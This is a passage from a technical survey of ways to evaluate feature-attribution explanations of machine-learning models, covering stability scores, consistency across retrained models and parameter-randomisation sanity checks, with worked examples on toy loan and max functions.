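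4. They make at least 100 copies this way and drop any whose predicted class has changed.

The score is the average Spearman correlation between the input's attributions and those of each slightly changed copy. The Swiss roll, a set of points that form a rolled-up sheet, illustrates the method. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 pushes copies off the sheet, but copies moved about 30% of the way towards a neighbouring medoid stay on it.

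On a dataset about people's incomes, attributions were more stable under changes that followed the data manifold than under random noise. This is weak evidence for the method, because Vascotto and colleagues had already required any good estimator to give higher scores on the manifold. The two kinds of changes may also have differed in size, since the experimenters tuned each kind only so that at least 95% of the changed copies kept their class.

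Their other, more informative test trained three networks of similar accuracy on each dataset and checked whether the networks disagreed on the inputs with low stability. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With an explanation merged from three explainers, the medoid method did better than random noise on five of the seven datasets where the networks disagreed at all. On the income data, random noise scored clearly higher, 0.83 to 0.70, and on a white wine dataset both were slightly worse than guessing. So moving along the manifold often helps to find inputs on which the networks disagree, but not reliably. An attribution can be correct where the networks disagree and wrong where they agree, so this test doesn't show which sampling method is the better guide to correctness.

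### A perfect score for a useless explainer

The explainer that returns (2, 2, −2) for every loan applicant never changes its attribution, so better sampling cannot help. Its max-sensitivity and local Lipschitz estimate are zero for any radius, noise or distance measure. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets the best possible value of their own score, and they present low sensitivity as only part of what a user should want.

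*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* converts the average change in an attribution, Δ, into a reliability score, 1/(1 + Δ), which equals 1 when the attribution doesn't change. In its experiments, mutual information and HSIC, a related dependence measure, consistently scored higher than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. But these two measure how strongly a feature is associated with the output across the data, so a slight change to one applicant would hardly affect them. Someone who looked only at the ranking would therefore choose a method that doesn't explain individual predictions. The paper labels the two measures "non-explanatory reference baselines" and says that its score should complement faithfulness tests.

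### A bad score for a correct explainer

The reverse failure is already visible in max(x₁, x₂). Between the inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), the correct gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gradient moves by √2 and the input by 0.01 × √2, a Lipschitz ratio of 100, yet the output is 1.00 at both. (Just across the line x₁ = x₂ the ratio is close to 200, and for inputs nearer the line it is higher still.) Other explainers give very different ratios for the same two inputs:

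| Explainer | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Shapley value, baseline of zeros | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |
| Constant | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The first three rows are exact by their own definitions. The Shapley value is stable because it is based on removing features. If x₁ is removed, x₂ can almost replace it, so the two share the credit nearly equally. The gradient describes tiny changes, and tiny changes to x₂ have no effect on the output until x₂ overtakes x₁. Someone who switched from the gradient to the Shapley value because of these ratios would be answering a different question, rather than answering the original one more accurately.

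The high ratio shows that the gradient at (1.00, 0.99) cannot be carried over to an input only 0.014 away. A loan officer who wants to apply one applicant's explanation to similar applicants needs to know that, but the ratio isn't evidence that the explanation was wrong for the first applicant.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether explanations should be robust when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the purpose. A developer debugging the model probably wants to see everything that influenced the output, including unstable artefacts. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data may need an explanation that is even more stable than the model. The second goal is legitimate, but it conflicts with faithfulness because the explanation would have to leave out things the model used.

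### Comparing the attribution's change with the model's

A natural repair is to let an attribution move as much as the model does, and to penalise only the excess. Yeh and colleagues prove a result that supports this. Take the output drops that an attribution predicts for a set of input changes I, and let A be the most that these predictions move, on average, within radius r of x. Let B and B′ be the most that the model's own output moves near x and near the changed input x − I. If A is larger than B + B′, then somewhere within the radius the infidelity is at least

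$$\left(\frac{A - B - B'}{2}\right)^2$$

Excess movement therefore proves an error, but only for the chosen changes I. One example is the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) at (1.00, 0.99), with r = 0.1 for each feature. If I sets one of the two features to zero, each with equal probability, A is about 1 and B and B′ are 0.1 each, so the infidelity must reach at least 0.16 somewhere nearby. (At the input itself it is 0.49, because the gradient predicts that removing x₁ will lower the output by 1.00, when it lowers it by only 0.01.) If I is vanishingly small, so is A, and the theorem gives no reason to fault the gradient. This agrees with the table above, since the flip is an error for a user asking about removing features but correct for one asking about tiny changes.

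Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, build the comparison into the score. They divide the relative change in the attribution by a change D in the input or the model, and take the maximum over copies with the same predicted class:

$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\big(D(x, x'),\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

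The division inside the numerator is feature by feature, and ε_min is a small floor that keeps the denominator from being zero. Higher scores mean less stable attributions, despite the word "stability" in the metrics' names. The three versions differ only in D. Relative input stability uses the relative change in the input. Relative representation stability uses the relative change in an internal representation R, such as the activity of a hidden layer. Relative output stability uses the change in the logits h, the raw scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities.

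On the max example, the numerator runs into trouble at once. The attribution (1, 0) contains a zero, and the floor ε_min protects only the denominator. Any program has to substitute something small for that zero, and the substitute then largely determines the score. Call the resulting numerator N. It is the same for all three versions, so they can still be compared:

| Version | D | D in the max example | Score |
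|---|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | ‖(x − x′)/x‖ | 0.014 | about 70 N |
| Relative representation stability | ‖(R(x) − R(x′))/R(x)‖ | 2.0 | about 0.5 N |
| Relative output stability | ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ | 0 | N/ε_min |

The representation here comes from a small network that computes max(x₁, x₂) for positive inputs as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The values entering the two ReLU units change from (0.99, 0.01) to (1.00, −0.01). The second value drops by 200% as the model switches from one feature to the other, so relative representation stability penalizes the flip much less than the input version does. Relative output stability penalizes it the most, because the output didn't change and the whole flip counts as excess. All three still give a constant explainer a perfect score of zero.

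Agarwal and colleagues tested explainers on 100 cases from each of three datasets, covering credit risk, bail decisions and income, with 50 noisy copies per case. No explainer was completely stable. SmoothGrad was the most stable on the representation and output versions of the measure, by an average of 12.7%. This is roughly what one would expect, since SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies. The experiment had no known correct attributions to compare against, so there was no way to tell whether SmoothGrad was also more correct.

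Kiourti and colleagues keep the ratio but accept only copies for which the predicted class's logit stays within a margin δ of its original value. They train a small image generator for each input to produce these copies. With this score, the explainers ranked in the same order on well-trained and badly trained networks, which removes the problem Kiourti and colleagues had found with ordinary sensitivity. However, their margin of δ = 5 was wide, since a shift of 5 in one logit can by itself change the odds of a class about 150-fold.

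In the max example, the correct gradient would still fail with a margin of zero, because the two outputs are identical. Local Surrogate Stability, described in *There is More to Attention* (2025), has the same weakness. It is based on the assumption that explanations should vary only when the model's behaviour does, and it measures behaviour by the output. That assumption fails in a realistic case, Ju and colleagues' sentiment classifier, which kept its label while switching to different words. Relative representation stability is better in principle, but it requires access to the model's internals and a layer in which the switch is visible.

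### Sensitivity Consistency

All these scores penalise an attribution for moving too much and never for moving too little. Tan (2025), in *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, looks for both. The idea is that the features whose removal disturbs the prediction should also be the ones whose removal disturbs the explanation. For an image, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of about 50 pixels.
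2. Generate thousands of random masks M, each of which keeps some patches and blanks out the rest.
3. For every mask, run the model on the masked image and record the change in its confidence, ΔP. Run the explainer on it too, and record the Spearman correlation ρ_s between the new attribution and the original one.
4. Build a prediction map by adding up the masks, each weighted by 1 − ΔP. A patch scores high if the prediction tends to survive when that patch is kept.
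5. Build an explanation map in the same way, with ρ_s as the weight.
6. Compute the Spearman correlation between the two maps. This is the Sensitivity Consistency score.

In symbols, with n masks,

$$S^{\text{pred}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - \Delta P_i)\, M_i, \qquad S^{\text{expl}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_s\big(\phi(x), \phi(x_i)\big)\, M_i, \qquad \text{score} = \rho_s\big(S^{\text{expl}}, S^{\text{pred}}\big)$$

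where x_i is the image under mask i. (The last line of the paper's pseudocode adds up a separate correlation for each mask, which doesn't match this definition.)

The max example can be worked by hand by starting from (1.00, 0.99), using the gradient as the explainer, and applying each mask that keeps at least one feature.

| Features kept | Output | ΔP | Gradient | ρ_s with the original (1, 0) |
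|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.00 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₁ only | 1.00 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.99 | 0.01 | (0, 1) | −1 |

The prediction map is (2, 1.99) and the explanation map is (2, 0). Both rank x₁ first, so the correct gradient gets a perfect score of 1. This is a weak test, because with only two features the score is almost always 1 or −1. It also shows a limit of using ranks, since the score is perfect even though removing x₁ barely changed the output and reversed the gradient.

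A constant explainer no longer gets a perfect score automatically. Its attribution correlates perfectly with itself under every mask, so each patch's value in the explanation map is just the number of masks that kept it. Here the map is (2, 2), so there is no ranking to compare. On a real image with random masks, the counts would differ slightly by chance. Since the same counts also enter the prediction map, a constant explainer might still score somewhat above zero when few patches matter to the prediction. Tan's baseline would not reveal this, because it uses a new random explanation for each image, and the scores of those explanations should average zero.

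The parameter version masks the network's weights instead of the image. It groups each layer's weights by channel, removes random groups, and compares which groups matter to the prediction with which matter to the explanation. Tan computes the correlation for each layer and averages the results. This took 10,000 masks per layer, so the experiments covered 100 images. The input version used 5,000 masks per image and covered 1,000 images.

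Tan tested six explainers: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation (the gradient with negative signals removed on the way back), layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score back through the layers in shares) and DeepLIFT (which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input). On handwritten digits, all but Grad-CAM had an average input score above 0.6. Scores were much lower on CIFAR-10, where DeepLIFT had the highest at 0.351. Layer-wise relevance propagation fell from 0.609 to −0.012, no better than a random explanation, and Grad-CAM scored only 0.052. On photographs of traffic signs, most results were similar to those on CIFAR-10, but the plain gradient's score fell sharply.

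Parameter scores were lower throughout. Even on the digits, the best score was 0.32, for Integrated Gradients, and on CIFAR-10 DeepLIFT was among the best with an average just above 0.1. Convolutional layers were more consistent than fully connected ones, which Tan attributes partly to how the method groups the weights. The low scores may therefore reflect the test as much as the explainers.

Masked images can be unlike the training data, which is also a problem for deletion curves, and Tan lists this among the method's main limitations. The method is also too slow for explainers that themselves need many model runs, so Tan left out LIME and SHAP.

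Finally, Tan ran a user study with a vision transformer, a larger and more modern image model, on ten ImageNet categories. Twenty-one participants rated explanations from 0 (hardly any information) to 10 (they felt they fully understood the basis of the prediction). Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM did well on both the participants' ratings and Sensitivity Consistency, and the other three explainers did poorly on both. Tan concludes that the score agrees to some extent with human intuition. But the participants could not know what the transformer was using, so their ratings measured plausibility. With only five explainers, the agreement could also easily be luck, and Grad-CAM had been close to random on CIFAR-10.

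## Consistency across retrained models

To test an explainer's consistency, an experimenter trains several models for the same task, keeps those with about the same accuracy, and runs the explainer on each one with the same inputs and settings. The models may differ in their random seed, the order of the training data, a single training example or their architecture. For each input, the experimenter compares the attributions from each pair of models, using a distance, a rank correlation or the overlap between the lists of top features, and then averages the results over pairs and inputs. Some researchers convert a distance d to the score 1/(1 + d), so that 1 means perfect agreement.

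### Two correct attributions for one prediction

Suppose a lender's data record income twice, in columns x₁ and x₂ that are always equal. Model A's score is x₁, and model B's is x₂. The models give every real applicant the same score, so no test on real applicants can show which is better. For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a baseline of zeros, the correct attributions are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B.

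| Explainer | Model A | Model B | Distance between them | Consistency, 1/(1 + d) | Error for each model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Constant | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

The explainer that is right about both models scores 0.41, while the one that is wrong about both gets a perfect score. Weighting explainers by consistency in a merged explanation would therefore favour the wrong one. Exact copies of a feature are rare, but many datasets contain near copies. In medical data, for example, the radius, perimeter and area of a tumour all measure its size.

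Some versions of the Shapley value also return (0.5, 0.5) here if income averages zero in the data. They replace an absent feature with what the remaining features imply about it. Since x₁ can be recovered exactly from x₂, either column is enough to compute model A's score, and the two share the credit. This correctly identifies which columns carry the information behind the score, but not which column model A uses, which someone planning to delete x₁ needs to know.

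### How much equally good models differ

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained 500 networks on each tabular dataset with different random seeds, and another 500 that each left out one training example. They drew 24 networks at a time and compared gradients for the same test case across all 276 pairs. As a baseline, they compared gradients for different cases within one network. The table gives the average share of the top five features that two attributions had in common.

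| Dataset | Same case, different seed | Same case, one training example removed | Different cases, same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Adult (income) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Seizure | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

On German Credit, two networks shared fewer than two of their top five features. On the seizure data, where the networks were about 97% accurate, two networks' explanations of the same case overlapped no more than one network's explanations of two unrelated cases. Some of the disagreement on German Credit comes with different predictions, since the networks did not all choose the same label for 57% of the test cases. On the other four datasets that figure was 6–10%, so different predictions explain much less of the disagreement there.

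Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can agree on every label and still have unrelated gradients. Their proof starts with any two-class classifier and any unrelated function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. In each region where the classifier assigns one label, they shift g up or down by a constant until its sign matches that label. The resulting classifier assigns the same labels as the original, but its gradients are those of g except close to the boundaries. Its scores may differ greatly from the original's, so the two match less closely than models A and B, which also agree on the scores.

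In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) changed even less between models, varying only the initial weights of 1,000 networks trained on each of five financial datasets. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, two networks' SmoothGrad attributions shared on average 65% of their top five features with matching signs. All five features and signs matched only 6% of the time.

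Such overlaps depend heavily on how many features there are. Their Adult data had only six, and two random lists of five out of six features share 83% on average. The measured agreement for SmoothGrad was also 0.83. (It is somewhat better than chance, because the signs had to match as well.)

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, measured consistency by training a simple classifier to tell from an attribution alone which of two models it came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M for a given pair, then over P pairs of models

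$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\text{pairs}} 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

so C is 1 when the classifier can only guess and 0 when it is always right. For networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, SHAP attributions had a consistency of 0.33. Single networks trained on handwritten digits scored between 0 and 0.07, although they were 95–99% accurate. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, scored 0.94.

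These scores are hard to compare with an overlap or a correlation. If one network always gave a pixel an attribution of 0.010 and another always gave it 0.011, a classifier could tell the networks apart every time, yet the difference would hardly matter to a user. The measure can also miss complete disagreement. Suppose model A used x₁ for half of the applicants and x₂ for the rest, and model B did the opposite. Their attributions would differ for every applicant, but both sets would contain the same mix of (1, 0) and (0, 1), so C would be 1.

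Recent work still finds large differences. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found that retraining made SHAP's ranking of features unstable on 68% of them. The ranking was of overall importance, averaged over many inputs, so averaging doesn't remove the problem. Coarser summaries may be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attribution maps vary with the seed, but reports that correlations computed from the scores of whole image regions stayed highly stable in two kinds of image network.

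### Explainer, training or data

Experimenters can get some way towards separating an explainer's errors from real differences between the models by changing one while holding the other fixed.

Ley and colleagues raised consistency without changing the explainer. They made copies of each of 24 networks, added random noise to each copy's first-layer biases, and averaged over the copies. On HELOC, with 20 copies per network, gradient agreement across the 276 pairs rose from 0.62 to 0.74 while accuracy stayed about the same. With more noise, agreement could keep rising even as accuracy fell, so higher consistency doesn't necessarily mean the models are better.

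Training networks to agree can also make them less accurate. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, trained ten networks together and penalised them whenever a discriminator could identify which network an attribution came from. Consistency rose on all six tasks. On a diabetes classification task it rose from 0.59 to 0.94, but accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. They warn that this kind of training is unstable, because the networks could avoid the penalty by giving every feature the same importance and ignoring the input.

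The support vector machines' score of 0.94 is also due more to the models than to SHAP. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so different random seeds lead to essentially the same model. The correct attribution therefore hardly changes, which makes the test closer to a repeatability test.

When features are correlated, training can favour one of them arbitrarily, and some algorithms then amplify that choice. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes how this happens in boosted trees, where each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it removes part of their shared signal. The remaining signal slightly favours the same feature, and this advantage accumulates over many trees.

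To test this, they simulated a group of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. In a single model, importance became more concentrated on one feature as the number of trees grew. The concentration stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independent models and averaged the results. In a random forest, each tree trains independently, so correlated features end up with roughly equal shares. The correct attributions should therefore be similar across retrained forests, and an explainer would look more consistent on them without being any better.

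Consistency also depends on the explainer. On the same type of chest X-ray network, SHAP had a consistency of 0.33 and Integrated Gradients 0.17. *Explanation Bias is a Product* uses this kind of comparison to argue that not all bias comes from the model, because if it did, all explainers would show the same bias on a model trained with the same seed. That reasoning works only if the explainers measure the same quantity, since those that measure different quantities can disagree without error.

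An explainer can also gain consistency by factoring in the input values, which are the same for every model. For example, two linear models with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) rank the features in opposite orders by weight. For the input (10, 1), however, the contributions are (20, 1) and (10, 2), which rank the features in the same order because the first input value is so large. This may partly explain why, in Ley and colleagues' experiments on a credit-default dataset, DeepSHAP, which produces contributions, scored 0.82 while SmoothGrad scored 0.49.

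Watson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the training of neural networks, because the explanations looked sound on infidelity and sensitivity. As evidence, they found that only the final layers were similar across digit classifiers trained from different seeds. Across architectures, consistency correlated only weakly with infidelity (0.4) and sensitivity (−0.3). The correlation with infidelity would suggest that more consistent architectures had slightly less faithful attributions, but the study covered only about nine architectures with SHAP, too few to establish a correlation of that size.

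A more direct check is to test each attribution on its own model and then on the other one. In the copied-income example, suppose an experimenter sets one of the two columns to zero, choosing each with equal probability, and computes the infidelity:

| Attribution | Infidelity on model A | Infidelity on model B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Each correct attribution fits its own model perfectly and fails on the other, so their disagreement reflects a real difference between the models. The constant explainer is mediocre on both. But this check works only because it creates applicants whose two income columns differ, and the data contains no such applicants. If the changes are restricted to realistic applicants, the check can no longer tell A from B.

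### MeGe and ReCo

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) proposes two measures that treat agreement between different models' explanations as evidence about what the models have learned. If a network recognises pandas by the black patches around their eyes, its explanation for a photograph of a panda should stay much the same when the network is retrained without that photograph. A change in the explanation suggests that the original network had memorised something specific to the photograph.

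They divide the training data into five parts and train five networks, each on four of the parts. For every image, they measure the distance between the explanation from the network that did not train on it and each of the other four networks' explanations. They sort these distances into two sets, one for pairs in which both networks classified the image correctly and one for pairs in which only one did. They discard pairs in which both were wrong.

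MeGe, short for mean generalizability, uses only the pairs in which both networks were right:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean distance}}$$

Their distance is 1 − |ρ_s|, where ρ_s is Spearman's correlation. Because of the absolute value, exactly opposite rankings count as identical. The attributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) would therefore get a perfect MeGe, though an exact reversal is very unlikely with thousands of pixels. (The distance also never exceeds 1, so MeGe should never be below 0.5. The paper nevertheless lists 0.40 for the gradient and 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet, so those figures must involve some other scaling.)

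ReCo, short for relative consistency, measures how well a distance threshold γ separates the two sets:

$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_\gamma\,\big[p(\gamma) + q(\gamma) - 1\big]$$

Here p(γ) is the share of pairs at distance γ or less in which both networks were right, and q(γ) is the share of pairs at a distance greater than γ in which only one was right. Suppose the distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 when both networks are right, and 0.5 and 0.7 when only one is. The best threshold is γ = 0.6, which gives p = 4/5, q = 1 and a ReCo of 0.8.

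A constant explainer gets a perfect MeGe with most distance measures, but its ReCo is poor because the distances between its explanations are all the same and no threshold can separate them. However, ReCo assumes that networks with conflicting predictions must have different explanations, which isn't always true. Two lenders could use the same formula, give an applicant the same score of 7, and reach opposite decisions because one approves at 7 and the other at 8. The contributions to the score, (6, 4, −3), are correct for both lenders, yet ReCo would count the match as an inconsistency.

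Fel and colleagues compared their measures, MeGe and ReCo, with faithfulness correlation on networks with partly randomised weights or mislabelled training data. MeGe and ReCo fell as the randomisation or mislabelling increased, while faithfulness correlation, which measures fidelity, barely changed. The researchers conclude that fidelity is essential but not enough for a trustworthy explanation. That is reasonable if trust includes trust in the model. But the result does not count against fidelity as a test of correctness, because an explanation can accurately describe a bad network.

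They therefore suggest checking fidelity before the other two scores. On ImageNet, RISE, which estimates importance by hiding random parts of the image, did well on all three, scoring 0.67 for fidelity, 0.66 for MeGe and 0.59 for ReCo. SmoothGrad scored 0.48 for fidelity and only 0.02 for ReCo.

The network affected these scores at least as much as the explainer did. On CIFAR-10, Fel and colleagues replaced ordinary networks with comparably accurate 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output cannot change by more than the input does. SmoothGrad's ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 and the plain gradient's rose from 0.15 to 0.81, but the ReCo of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, fell from 0.49 to 0.24.

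### When the question is about the data

The case against consistency assumes that the user wants to understand one particular model. A medical researcher who trains a network to find out which measurements predict a disease doesn't care about the random seed, so consistency is reasonable to demand.

Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model relies on it more, a stable ranking is the same for all the models, and a complete ranking has no ties. In the example of the copied income columns, a complete ranking must put either x₁ or x₂ first. If it puts x₁ first, stability requires the same order for model B, which uses only x₂, so the ranking is unfaithful to B. If it puts x₂ first, it is unfaithful to model A.

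One solution is to allow ties, which averaging the attributions of many models produces. The average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5). The constant explainer returned the same numbers, but here they are correct because they describe the averaged model (x₁ + x₂)/2. For Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, the average attribution is always the attribution of the averaged model.

Averaging across models makes attributions considerably more consistent. In Ley and colleagues' experiments, combining four networks raised SmoothGrad's agreement on HELOC from 0.65 to 0.81. On a breast cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues raised the stability of SHAP rankings from 0.376 for a single boosted model to 0.925 by training 200 models with varied settings and averaging over a diverse selection of up to 30 good ones. Retraining with different seeds and averaging raised it to about 0.86. On simulated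 data with a correlation of 0.9, a single very large model had a stability of 0.938, lower than both an ordinary single model (0.958) and the averages (about 0.98).

The number of models needed to rank two features depends on how close they are in importance. If Δ is the true gap between their average attributions and σ is the standard deviation, across models, of the difference between their attributions, Caraker and colleagues' formula requires about 2.71 σ²/Δ² models. That is 11 models when Δ is half of σ and 271 when Δ is a tenth of σ. With normally distributed noise, this leaves about a 5% chance of ranking the features in the wrong order. If the features are exact copies of each other, Δ is zero, so no number of models is enough and the correct result is a tie.

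In these experiments on boosted trees, Caraker and colleagues also measured "accuracy", defined as agreement with a target that divides credit equally within each correlated group. They acknowledge that they chose this target. A high score therefore shows that averaging recovers the intended description of the data, but it is little evidence that the averaged explanation describes any single model correctly.

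The difference matters when a lender uses one model to make decisions and averages over others to explain them. Caraker and colleagues present this as an advantage because the deployed model stays unchanged. They also object that the reason given to a rejected applicant can depend on the training seed, but the decision may depend on the seed in the same way. If model A rejected the applicant, the reason was x₁, even if model A was chosen arbitrarily. A lender that wants an averaged explanation to be faithful should also use the averaged model to make its decisions.

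In *Partial order*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) object to averaging because it hides how much the models disagree. They rank two features only when all good models agree on their order. They also require that the confidence intervals of the two attributions don't overlap, to allow for sampling error in the explainer.

One test used 1,115 networks that predicted house prices from 20 features, and applied Integrated Gradients to their predictions for the most expensive house in the test set. The networks all agreed on which of two features mattered more for only 34 of the 190 possible pairs. They all ranked the area of the first floor as most important. When the attributions were averaged across networks, the lack of a second floor ranked third, with an effect of about −$17,000, but there was no feature that every network ranked below it.

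Adding a model can remove a comparison from a partial order but can never reverse it, whereas it can reverse one based on averages. However, a single odd model can remove a comparison that a thousand others support, so the result depends on which models count as good. Laberge and colleagues included networks that beat a random forest on the test data. They also needed many networks, since even with 128, up to 30 of the 190 pairs could still differ from the final result. Requiring all models to agree also doesn't remove an error that the explainer makes on every model.

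## Response to a damaged model

An explainer that returns (2, 2, −2) for every applicant scores perfectly on repeatability, stability and consistency, but damaging the model shows that its explanations don't depend on the model's weights. Suppose someone replaces the weights in the lender's formula, (2, 1, −3), with the random numbers (−1, 2, 0.5). The applicant's correct contributions change from (6, 4, −3) to (−3, 8, 0.5), but the explainer still returns (2, 2, −2).

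Disagreement between reruns is evidence of error, but when a change to the model alters the correct attribution, agreement is evidence of error instead. If the correct attributions for the intact and damaged models are a distance D apart, an explainer that returns the same numbers for both must be at least D/2 from the correct attribution for one of them. Here D is about 10.5, so that error is at least about 5.25.

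### The parameter randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built a test on this idea:

1. Explain a trained network's prediction for an image.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and explain the same image again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. After every step, compare the new attribution with the original one.

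An explainer fails if its attributions are still similar to the originals after every layer has been randomised. In a second version, the experimenter randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues compared attributions by rank correlation, with and without signs, and by two measures of image similarity, one of which was SSIM, which compares two pictures patch by patch.

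The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps hardly changed even when all of the network's weights were randomized.

In a companion test, the experimenters damaged the training data by shuffling the labels, then trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network had learned nothing about what digits look like, yet guided backpropagation still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially.

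Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing explainers to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a photograph without using any model. They trace the edges in a simple network that applies one 3 × 3 filter, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. This pattern is constant within a uniform region and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. However, the edges are part of this network's correct gradient, so some similarity between the explanations of a trained and a random network can be legitimate. This became the main theme of the later criticism.

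### Keeping or dropping the signs

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the experimenters kept the signs of the attributions. When they did, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they used absolute values instead, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

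Yeh and colleagues ran the check on ResNet-50, an image classifier, and randomised only its final layer. The table gives the average rank correlation between attributions for the original and the randomised network. "Square" is their own explainer, which minimises infidelity for changes that remove square patches of the image.

| Explainer | Signs kept | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
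| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square | 0.13 | 0.28 |

Every explainer passes when attributions keep their signs, but with absolute values, all except Square seem to depend little on what the final layer learned. The gradient with SmoothGrad moves from the lowest correlation to a tie for the highest when signs are dropped. Yeh and colleagues take Square's 0.28 correlation for absolute values as support for the idea that low infidelity goes with faithfulness, but Square has no clear advantage when signs are kept.

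A two-layer version of the lender's formula shows how this can happen to an explainer that makes no mistakes. The first layer computes the original score, and the second multiplies it by a weight w, which is 1 in the intact model. Randomising the second layer replaces w with a random value, so the correct contributions become w × (6, 4, −3).

| New w | Correct contributions | Correlation with signs | Correlation of absolute values |
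|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3, 2, −1.5) | 1 | 1 |
| −0.5 | (−3, −2, 1.5) | −1 | 1 |

If w is equally likely to be positive or negative, the correlation averages 0 when the attributions keep their signs and 1 when only their absolute values are compared. The explainer is correct every time, yet it passes the first version of the test and fails the second. ResNet-50's final layer has many weights, so the effect should be weaker there, but Yeh and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern.

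Keeping the signs is the better default because dropping them discards information the explainer supplied. But keeping them makes the test easy to pass, since an explainer that returned w × (2, 2, −2) would also average 0, even though its proportions are wrong.

*A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), a response to the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), describes a further problem with using absolute values on handwritten digits. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel exactly zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros raise the rank correlation of the absolute values. Two lists of otherwise random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 when half of the positions are zero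 in both.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of absolute values dropped from nearly 1 to about 0.4. It fell no further because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input, which is the same for both networks. Multiplying the images by random numbers instead of gradients gave almost the same correlation, 0.424. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also reports that this multiplication carries the input's patterns into the attributions, and that conclusions from images don't transfer directly to text.

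Someone who looks at a heat map of absolute values may still see much the same picture for a trained network and a random one. So Adebayo and colleagues' warning about judging maps by eye holds, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that the display of attributions needs more work.

The choice of similarity measure can also reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports that RISE's maps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.999 but a rank correlation of −0.076. Cosine similarity is high for any two maps that are nearly flat and positive. For example, it is 0.9999 for (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00), which rank the features in opposite orders. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), rank correlation was the measure that stayed high. After randomisation of the last three layers of an image network, maps from SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, had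 a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals but an SSIM of only about 0.5.

### When the correct attribution barely moves

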